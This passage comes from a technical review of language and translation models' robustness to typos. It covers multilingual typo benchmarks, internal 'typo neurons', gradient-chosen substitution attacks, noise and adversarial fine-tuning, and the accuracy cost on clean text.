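Errors from robust systems can also be harder to notice. NLLB and GPT-3.5 still produced fluent English as swaps in the French source increased, so a reader who sees only the translation may not realize that a typo changed its meaning.

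### Tests in twelve languages

Zhao and colleagues found larger losses when they tested 18 open models in twelve languages, using typos from MulTypo, their keyboard-based generator. The models were Gemma 3 (2025), Qwen3 (2025) and OLMo 2 (2024 and 2025), each in three sizes, with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The prompts included three worked examples, and the typos affected only the task text, not the instructions.

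The tasks were natural language inference, reading comprehension, general knowledge questions, school mathematics and translation. With typos in 10 per cent of the words, Qwen3's inference score barely changed, while its reading comprehension score fell from over 50 to about 45. Its mathematics score fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 with typos in 70 per cent of the words. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos do the most harm in tasks that require reasoning or generating text.

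This conclusion depends partly on how one measures the loss. A model that guesses gets a third of the inference questions right but almost none of the mathematics problems. When the typo rate rose from 10 to 70 per cent, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters fell from 55.8 to 43.2 on inference and from 53.8 to 38.8 on mathematics. It lost 56 per cent of its margin over guessing on inference, but only 28 per cent of its mathematics score. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which makes the mathematics problems easier to recover.

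Larger models usually lost less of their score to typos. The table gives the percentage of their score on clean text that instruction-tuned models lost when 10 per cent of the words had typos, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

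Qwen3 does not follow the trend, so it would be unsafe to assume that the leading commercial models of 2026 do. Typos also lowered Qwen3's accuracy on a harder set of 60 competition mathematics problems in each of five languages, and the larger versions again lost less accuracy.

Neither instruction tuning nor more examples in the prompt made the models more robust. Instruction-tuned models scored higher overall but often lost at least as many points to typos as the base models did. In mathematics, the tuned Gemma 3 models fell from about 48 to 33 when 40 per cent of the words had typos. These losses are partly due to the tuned models' higher starting scores, which left them more points to lose.

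The next table gives the percentage lost in each language when 10 per cent of the words have typos. A negative number means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
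| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

Typos lowered scores least in English for Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, but Qwen3's scores fell less in four other languages than in English. The drops in Hindi and Bengali were fairly large in every model family, except that OLMo 2 scored only 20.3 in Bengali on clean text and so could not fall much further. The Arabic figures are less certain because human judges did not find MulTypo's Arabic typos realistic. Some datasets cover only some of the languages, so the averages do not all include the same tasks.

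Gemma 3 lost less quality when translating misspelled English than when translating misspelled text into English. TowerInstruct showed the same pattern in Peters and Martins' experiments, with slopes for character swaps between −17 and −20 from English and between −26 and −29 into English. NLLB, which trained on many more languages, had slopes of about −20 in both directions. The amount of training text in the source language could explain this difference, though the experiments did not vary that amount.

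Compressing a model does not seem to make it less robust. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (2024) on trivia questions. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 did not reduce accuracy under typos and other small changes. With a fixed amount of memory, a larger 4-bit model did better on altered questions than a smaller 16-bit one. However, that comparison averages 15 kinds of change, including added emoji and slang, so it is only weak evidence about typos.

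### Does exposure to typos explain the robustness?

If models become robust by learning from misspelled web text, they should handle human errors better than random ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in four languages, comparing typos generated by MulTypo with random edits that ignored the keyboard and with real edits from Wikipedia. With 10 per cent of the words altered, the average score over the five tasks was 53.0 with MulTypo, 51.4 with the Wikipedia edits and 49.8 with random edits. At 70 per cent, the averages were 41.0, 32.2 and 32.7 respectively.

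Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar human typos in pretraining. MulTypo's results fit this explanation, but at the higher rate the Wikipedia edits were as harmful as random ones. Some of those edits change the meaning of a word, which could hide a benefit from exposure to typos. A better test would pretrain the same model twice, once with the misspellings in its training text and once with them corrected.

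Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through pretraining. They gave it the same programming problems with and without typos, and compared the last token's hidden state (the vector the network computes for it) at each layer. They also split words into different tokens without changing the spelling, such as *prob* and *able* instead of *probable*.

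The displacement caused by different splits of a word shrank considerably during training but did not disappear. The model thus learned to treat different splits similarly, although its training text always split words in the standard way. This could help with typos, which also break words into unusual tokens. The average displacement caused by typos levelled off in every layer except the last, where it grew. That growth may be a matter of scale, because the last layer's state is only a rescaled version of the one before it. The typo experiment measured only changes inside the model, not whether its answers were right.

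### What happens inside the model

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looks for the parts of a model that respond to typos. The models had to name the word that fits a definition, such as *cygnet* for "a young swan". A program then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of the definition, changing *young* to *youneg*, for example.

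A neuron might respond to *youneg* only because the tokenizer splits it into *you* and *neg*. The experiment therefore included correctly spelled words split into the same number of tokens, such as *y* and *oung*. Each neuron n received the score

$$\Delta_n=s_n^{\text{typo}}-\max\big(s_n^{\text{clean}},\,s_n^{\text{split}}\big)$$

where s_n is the neuron's average activation on each kind of text. The 0.5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores counted as typo neurons. In Gemma 2 (2024), many were in the early layers, while Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (2024) and Qwen2.5 (2024) had more in the late layers. All the models also had many in the middle layers, which combine information from the whole context.

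The table shows Gemma 2's accuracy before and after switching off its typo neurons. Accuracy on clean text starts at 100 per cent because the test contained only definitions the model had answered correctly.

| Parameters | Clean, all neurons | Clean, typo neurons off | One typo, all neurons | One typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 100% | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
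| 27 billion | 100% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, so the typo neurons do matter. But switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy on clean text about as much as on misspelled text, or more. They seem to help the model recognize words in general, rather than act as a separate spelling corrector.

Attention heads combine information from different tokens. The heads that changed most under typos spread their attention more widely over the context. But in the two larger models, switching off these heads did less damage than switching off random ones.

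*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) predict altered encyclopedia text. When typos replaced 5 per cent of the characters with neighbouring keys, the smallest GPT-2's average loss per token rose from 3.92 to 5.91, which makes a typical token about seven times less probable. Part of the rise probably comes from having to predict the typos themselves. The loss rose by nearly the same amount in Qwen2.5, which is five years newer, but the comparison is rough because the models use different tokenizers.

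They also compared random substitutions with ones chosen by gradient, applying HotFlip's method to whole tokens instead of characters. The program picked positions at random, used the gradient to select 50 possible replacements for each, then measured their actual effect and kept the most harmful. The random control replaced tokens in the same positions. Chosen tokens did more damage than random ones in all six models. With up to 5 per cent of tokens replaced, the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 5.38 with chosen tokens and 4.81 with random ones, while the larger Qwen2.5 had losses of 4.48 and 3.92.

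The choice of replacement therefore matters even when the positions are the same. But the attack could insert any token, including an unrelated word, so the result does not show how much harm an attacker could do with typos that leave the intended word clear to a reader.

### Fine-tuning language models on noisy text

Some systems still gain from training on noisy text. When Peters and Martins fine-tuned OPUS on MTNT's English–French translations of Reddit comments, its COMET score on the test comments rose from 77.51 to 79.37. Fine-tuning raised NLLB's score from 79.20 to 80.85. Fine-tuned OPUS scored slightly higher than NLLB without fine-tuning, which has 14 times as many parameters. Since few words in MTNT are misspelled, most of the gain probably comes from learning the vocabulary and style of Reddit comments.

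Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it cheaper to fine-tune a large model, because it leaves the pretrained weights W₀ fixed and trains only two small matrices, B and A. If a typo changes a layer's input from H to H + ε, the layer's output becomes

$$(H+\varepsilon)(W_0+BA^{\top})=H(W_0+BA^{\top})+\varepsilon W_0+\varepsilon BA^{\top}$$

Fine-tuning cannot change W₀, but large values in B and A can amplify the effect of the typo through εBAᵀ. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalizes large values in these matrices. For summarization, it also adds a consistency term that divides a summary into segments, compares the model's internal vectors for each segment under the clean and altered input, and penalizes the segments that change most. A term that compares whole outputs could miss a change to a single name or number.

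Li and colleagues report that their method made summaries more robust to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, while still performing competitively on clean text. The gains also carried over to other datasets better than those from methods that compare whole outputs. This is evidence that fine-tuning can still help a language model, but the method trains for several kinds of change at once, so the benefit is not specific to typos.

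Three other studies add noise directly to the fine-tuning data:

- *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) alters 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the instructions used in instruction tuning. It concludes that this may be a simple way to make models more resilient to noisy requests, but it concerns altered instructions in general rather than typos in particular.
- *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) fine-tunes six code models on different kinds of altered text, including random character typos. It tests them on clean text and on the same level of alteration as in training, which makes it more informative about familiar noise than about new kinds.
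- *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) adds wrong labels, grammatical errors or typos to the training data of GPT-2, Llama 2 (2023) and Qwen2 (2024). Wrong labels did the most harm, while typos occasionally improved performance slightly. Typos in fine-tuning data are thus not necessarily harmful, but this does not show that they make a model more robust to typos in use.

### Can byte-level models replace noise training?

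ByT5 (2022) and the Byte Latent Transformer (2025) take bytes as input instead of subword tokens. Peters and Martins say the evidence that this makes models more robust is mixed, and note that byte-level models are much slower because their sequences are longer. The Byte Latent Transformer reduces this slowdown by grouping bytes into patches.

Like the tokenizer comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, Peters and Martins' Korean results suggest that splitting words into small tokens is not enough to make a model robust to typos. GPT-3.5 splits a Korean word into 4.2 tokens on average, compared with 1.2 for an English word, so a Korean typo leaves more of the word's tokens intact. Yet its slope for swaps was −20.89 from Korean to English, compared with −4.46 from English to French. TowerInstruct splits Korean words even further, into 6.4 tokens on average, but its slope of −26.16 was slightly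 worse than the −22.89 of NLLB, which averages 2.0 tokens per word.

These systems differ in much more than their tokenizers, and both language models probably saw far less Korean than English in training. But the comparison shows that a model can receive most of a word's pieces unchanged and still translate the word badly. A byte-level model may therefore also need enough text in a language, or training on misspellings, to learn which words the altered sequences stand for.

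## What does robustness cost on clean text?

Most text that reaches a deployed model has no typos, so even a small loss on clean text can outweigh a large gain on misspelled text. The table compares clean-text scores before and after robustness training, and includes one front end. The translation scores are BLEU, the name-recognition score is F1, and the others are accuracy in per cent. The third column shows how much correctly spelled text remained in the training data.

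| Experiment | Training or defence | Correct text in training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk, French | Shuffled words (Rand) | Almost none | 42.54 | 39.53 | −3.01 |
| Belinkov and Bisk, French | Natural errors (Nat) | 60% of words | 42.54 | 28.77 | −13.77 |
| Belinkov and Bisk, French | Mix of Rand, Key and Nat | About 20% of words | 42.54 | 36.97 | −5.57 |
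| Heigold and colleagues, BPE | Mixed noise | Half the sentences | 31.6 | 30.4 | −1.2 |
| Heigold and colleagues, letters | Mixed noise | Half the sentences | 30.7 | 30.6 | −0.1 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues, German | Random edits | 60% of words | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues, French | Random edits | 60% of words | 39.61 | 39.94 | +0.33 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues, Czech | Random edits | 60% of words | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 |
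| Ebrahimi and colleagues, French | Gradient-chosen edits | Clean copy | 37.54 | 37.15 | −0.39 |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, news topics | Gradient-chosen flips | Clean copy | 91.73 | 92.35 | +0.62 |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, news topics | Random flips | Clean copy | 91.73 | 91.40 | −0.33 |
| Namysl and colleagues, names | Random edits | Clean copy | 87.4 | 87.6 | +0.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues, film reviews | Random augmentation | Clean copy | 90.3 | 90.2 | −0.1 |
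| Pruthi and colleagues, film reviews | Adversarial training | Clean copy | 90.3 | 89.6 | −0.7 |
| Pruthi and colleagues, film reviews | Neutral-word front end | Classifier unchanged | 90.3 | 88.3 | −2.0 |

The largest losses come from Belinkov and Bisk's training, which replaced the clean text with a misspelled copy. Methods that kept much of the clean text changed the score by about a point or less. These comparisons mix different models, tasks and kinds of noise, but Ebrahimi and colleagues obtained similar losses with the replacement method. When they retrained the French system this way, its clean score fell by 1.5 points with shuffled words, 4.5 with keyboard typos and 11.2 with natural errors. The three kinds of noise ranked in the same order in German and Czech.

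### Why correct spellings matter in training

Suppose a share c of the training examples is clean. The average training loss is then

$$L_{\text{train}}=c\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-c)\,L_{\text{noisy}}$$

Since losses are never negative, the clean loss is at most L_train/c, where L_train is the training loss and c is the fraction of training examples that are clean. If half the examples are clean, the clean loss is at most twice the training loss. If none are, training does not directly limit the clean loss, and the model has to learn the correct spellings from the misspelled ones.

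The share of correct words does not fully explain the results, however. Belinkov and Bisk's natural errors left 60 per cent of the French training words intact, the same share as Karpukhin and colleagues' random edits. Yet training on the natural errors lowered the French score on clean text by almost 14 points, while training on the random edits did not lower it at all. This is probably because Karpukhin and colleagues spread the errors over all words, while Belinkov and Bisk misspelled the same words every time.

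The variety of misspellings also matters. Training on keyboard typos alone, with an error in every word, lowered Belinkov and Bisk's clean French score only to 38.49. Training on natural errors alone gave a clean score of 28.77, and mixing in keyboard typos raised it to 38.47 without adding any clean sentences. If a word has only two or three recorded misspellings, a model can memorize each as a separate string. Keyboard typos change different letters in different places, so a model can probably learn which letters usually belong to the word and then recognize the correct spelling.

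If typos are rare, even a small loss on clean text can outweigh the gains on misspelled text. Karpukhin and colleagues tested their German system at several rates of natural errors. Noise training lowered its score by 0.67 points on clean text and raised it by 0.22 when 2.4 per cent of words were misspelled. Linear interpolation puts the break-even point at about 1.8 per cent. The same calculation gives about 2.3 per cent for the Czech system, while the French system gained at every rate. About 2 per cent of the English words in MTNT's Reddit comments are misspelled, so noise training might bring little net benefit there.

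### Experiments that vary only the noise

Namysl and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the noise rate. They trained the same name-finding network on English news with different rates of random character edits, alongside the clean text. Most of these models matched or exceeded the original model's score on clean text, and noise rates between 10 and 30 per cent gave the best results.

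They separately varied α, the weight of the loss on the misspelled copy, while keeping the weight of the clean loss at 1. The best values were between 0.5 and 2. The clean score was lower at α = 5, where the clean loss makes up only 1/(1 + 5), or 17 per cent, of the total weight, compared with 50 per cent at α = 1. This is more direct evidence for the explanation based on the clean share than a comparison between studies, though it covers only one task and one network.

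Namysl and colleagues suspected the same trade-off in their later work with learned error generators. The generators changed about 18 per cent of the words in one training set and 19.5 per cent in another, and the team believed this had shifted the balance from accuracy on clean text towards accuracy on noisy text.

For large language models, *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* varied the share of altered instructions from none to all. The table gives scores on unaltered tests for two Llama 3.1 models. MMLU tests knowledge, BBH tests difficult reasoning, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

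| Model and test | 0% altered | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, MMLU | 65.8 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, BBH | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | 58.4 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| 70 billion parameters, MMLU | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| 70 billion parameters, BBH | 81.8 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
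| 70 billion parameters, GSM8K | 82.3 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 |

The scores do not decline steadily, even when every instruction was altered. The smaller model's BBH score moves up and down by about 3 points with no clear pattern, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the noise.

This is weak evidence about typos, because misspelling was only one of six alterations that the program used equally often. The others deleted, inserted, replaced or shuffled words. Even when every instruction was altered, only about one in six contained misspellings. A quarter of the words in those instructions were misspelled, and the text that accompanied them stayed clean. The models had also learned correct spelling in pretraining, unlike a translation model trained from scratch on misspelled text, and fine-tuning lasted a single pass with most of their parameters fixed.

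### When a typo is another word

Some edits turn one real word into another, as when the German *nacht* ("night") becomes *nackt* ("naked"). If the translation stays the same, the edit trains the model to translate *nackt* as "night". Ebrahimi and colleagues, who give this example, excluded such edits, as *HotFlip* did.

How much harm a collision does depends on how often each word occurs. If w is the intended word and v the string in the noisy text, the probability that v stands for w is

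$$P(w\mid v)=\frac{f_w\,q(v\mid w)}{f_w\,q(v\mid w)+f_v\,q(v\mid v)}$$

Here f is a word's frequency, q(v|w) is the probability that the program turns w into v, and q(v|v) is the probability that it leaves v alone. The formula ignores other words that could become v. Suppose *nacht* is 100 times as common as *nackt*. With a 30-letter alphabet, Karpukhin and colleagues' noise turns *nacht* into *nackt* with probability 0.1 × 1/5 × 1/29, or about 0.0007, and leaves *nackt* unchanged 60 per cent of the time. About 10 per cent of occurrences of *nackt* in the training text would then mean "night". The surrounding words would usually show which meaning is right.

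If the program changes every word, q(v|v) is zero and every occurrence of v is a misspelling of another word. Belinkov and Bisk's Swap noise has this effect on four-letter words, which have only one pair of inner letters to exchange. It turns every *Wien* ("Vienna") into *Wein* ("wine") and vice versa. A model trained only on this text learns to read each word as the other.

Such collisions may help explain why the Swap-trained models scored higher on swapped text than on clean text in all three languages. Shuffling the inner letters (Mid) leaves a typical four-letter word unchanged half the time. Training with Mid lowered clean-text scores by only 0.08 points in French and 0.47 in German, compared with 3.53 and 2.13 for Swap. In Czech, however, Mid lowered the score slightly more than Swap did, so collisions and intact short words cannot fully explain the difference.

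Training on both clean and noisy copies of the data does not always prevent large losses on clean text. Si and colleagues trained Chinese question-answering models this way, and the models still lost 8 to 10 points on clean questions, perhaps because every homophone in the noisy copy is a real character with its own meaning.

### Limited capacity

A model also has to use some of its parameters and training time to learn strings that rarely or never occur in clean text. It should need more of both when it has to learn each misspelling separately. This fits Heigold and colleagues' finding that the BPE model lost more performance on clean text than the letter-based one.

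If capacity were the main constraint, larger models should lose less accuracy on clean text. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* reports less consistent gains for its smaller models and suggests there may be a limit to how much noise they can handle. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's clean scores barely changed on two of the three tests, so the experiment gives little direct support for a capacity limit.

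### Noise as regularization

Noise can also improve clean accuracy by preventing a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. Belinkov and Bisk and Karpukhin and colleagues both cite a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop, who showed that training with small random noise is equivalent to a form of regularization, a penalty that favours smoother models. For a model f with a squared-error loss and small noise ε of variance σ² in each input dimension,

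$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]\;\approx\;(f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$$

The approximation leaves out a term that averages to zero when the model fits the data well. The remaining penalty is large where the output changes steeply with the input. A smoother model may do worse on the training examples but better on new ones, especially when training data is scarce.

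This result applies only loosely to typos, which replace one letter's vector with another instead of shifting it slightly. The penalty therefore indicates the likely direction of the effect but not its size. Karpukhin and colleagues compare their noise to dropout, which already regularized their model, so the noise may have added less regularization.

Several small gains on clean text are consistent with regularization. Training with random edits raised Namysl and colleagues' clean F1 in five of eight combinations of dataset and word representation, with changes across all eight ranging from −0.31 to +0.57. With BERT vectors, the score fell by 0.07, but those vectors stayed fixed during training, so the experiment could not test whether the edits would damage BERT itself. Bergmanis and colleagues' translation systems also improved slightly on clean text after training on both a clean and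 a noisy copy of the data. However, both methods trained the model on more versions of each sentence, and some of the gain may come from the additional training.

### Does adversarial training improve clean accuracy?

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi and colleagues claim that adversarial training makes a classifier both more robust and more accurate on clean text. Their evidence is that error on AG-News fell from 8.27 to 7.65 per cent, a difference of about 47 of the 7,600 test articles. If the two error rates came from separate samples of this size, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.44 points, and the gain of 0.62 points could easily be due to chance. Both models classified the same articles, which probably makes the comparison more precise, but the paper gives no results from repeated training runs.

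Tuning may also have favoured the adversarially trained model. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose to flip 20 per cent of characters based on that model's accuracy on a development set (articles set aside for tuning). The model trained only on clean text had no such setting to tune.

Regularization could explain the gain, but training with random flips raised the error to 8.60 per cent. Gradient-chosen flips may regularize differently because training on them penalizes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, while many random flips hardly change the loss. The result comes from a single dataset, so the gain could also be due to chance.

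Later character-level experiments did not consistently reproduce the gain. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained translation models with gradient-chosen edits, the score on clean text fell by 0.39 points in French and 0.91 in Czech and stayed the same in German. Adding natural errors and shuffled words to this training changed the scores by +0.27 in French, −0.27 in German and −0.99 in Czech.

*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports improvements on standard clean translation tests. Its attacks replace whole words, so the result does not show that training on adversarial typos has the same benefit.

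Results on pretrained models are mixed. BERT's clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points after Pruthi and colleagues' adversarial training and by about 5 points after training on Charmer's attacks. Training on Zhang and colleagues' attack examples, however, raised a Chinese BERT's clean accuracy by 0.8 points. None of these experiments repeats HotFlip's procedure.

The two English results also suggest that stronger protection comes with a larger loss of accuracy on clean text. Pruthi and colleagues' adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by only about one point, while Charmer training raised it by about 36 points under the worst single edit that Charmer could find. On those figures, Charmer training improves overall accuracy only if more than about 13 per cent of inputs contain such an edit.

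### Losses that averages hide

A small change in average accuracy can hide a large change for a few words. Suppose names make up 2 per cent of the words in a test, and robust training raises the error rate on names from 5 to 10 per cent. Overall word accuracy falls by only 0.1 points, less than the normal variation between training runs. Heigold and colleagues' noise-trained translator made an error of this kind when it changed *Modi* to *Prodi* in a clean sentence.

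The loss of accuracy on clean text is easier to see with front ends. Pruthi and colleagues' neutral-word recognizer lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 2 points on film reviews. When BERT had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, the recognizer lowered accuracy from 89.0 to 84.0 per cent because it replaced correctly spelled names with *a*. That test had only 200 pairs, so the drop amounts to ten pairs. Passing unknown words through unchanged did not lower accuracy on the same pairs.

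The loss of accuracy on clean text also depends on how much the classifier could have learned from the rare words. A classifier that reads whole words could not tell unknown words apart anyway, and adding the neutral-word recognizer raised its accuracy on clean film reviews from 79.2 to 80.1 per cent.

Noise training does not necessarily make names harder to recognize. Namysl and colleagues tested models on English news with scanning errors and found that noise training reduced mistakes on every type of name, including names that the scanning errors had left intact. But the sentences around the intact names contained errors, and the models had trained specifically to find names, so the result may not extend to clean text or to other tasks.
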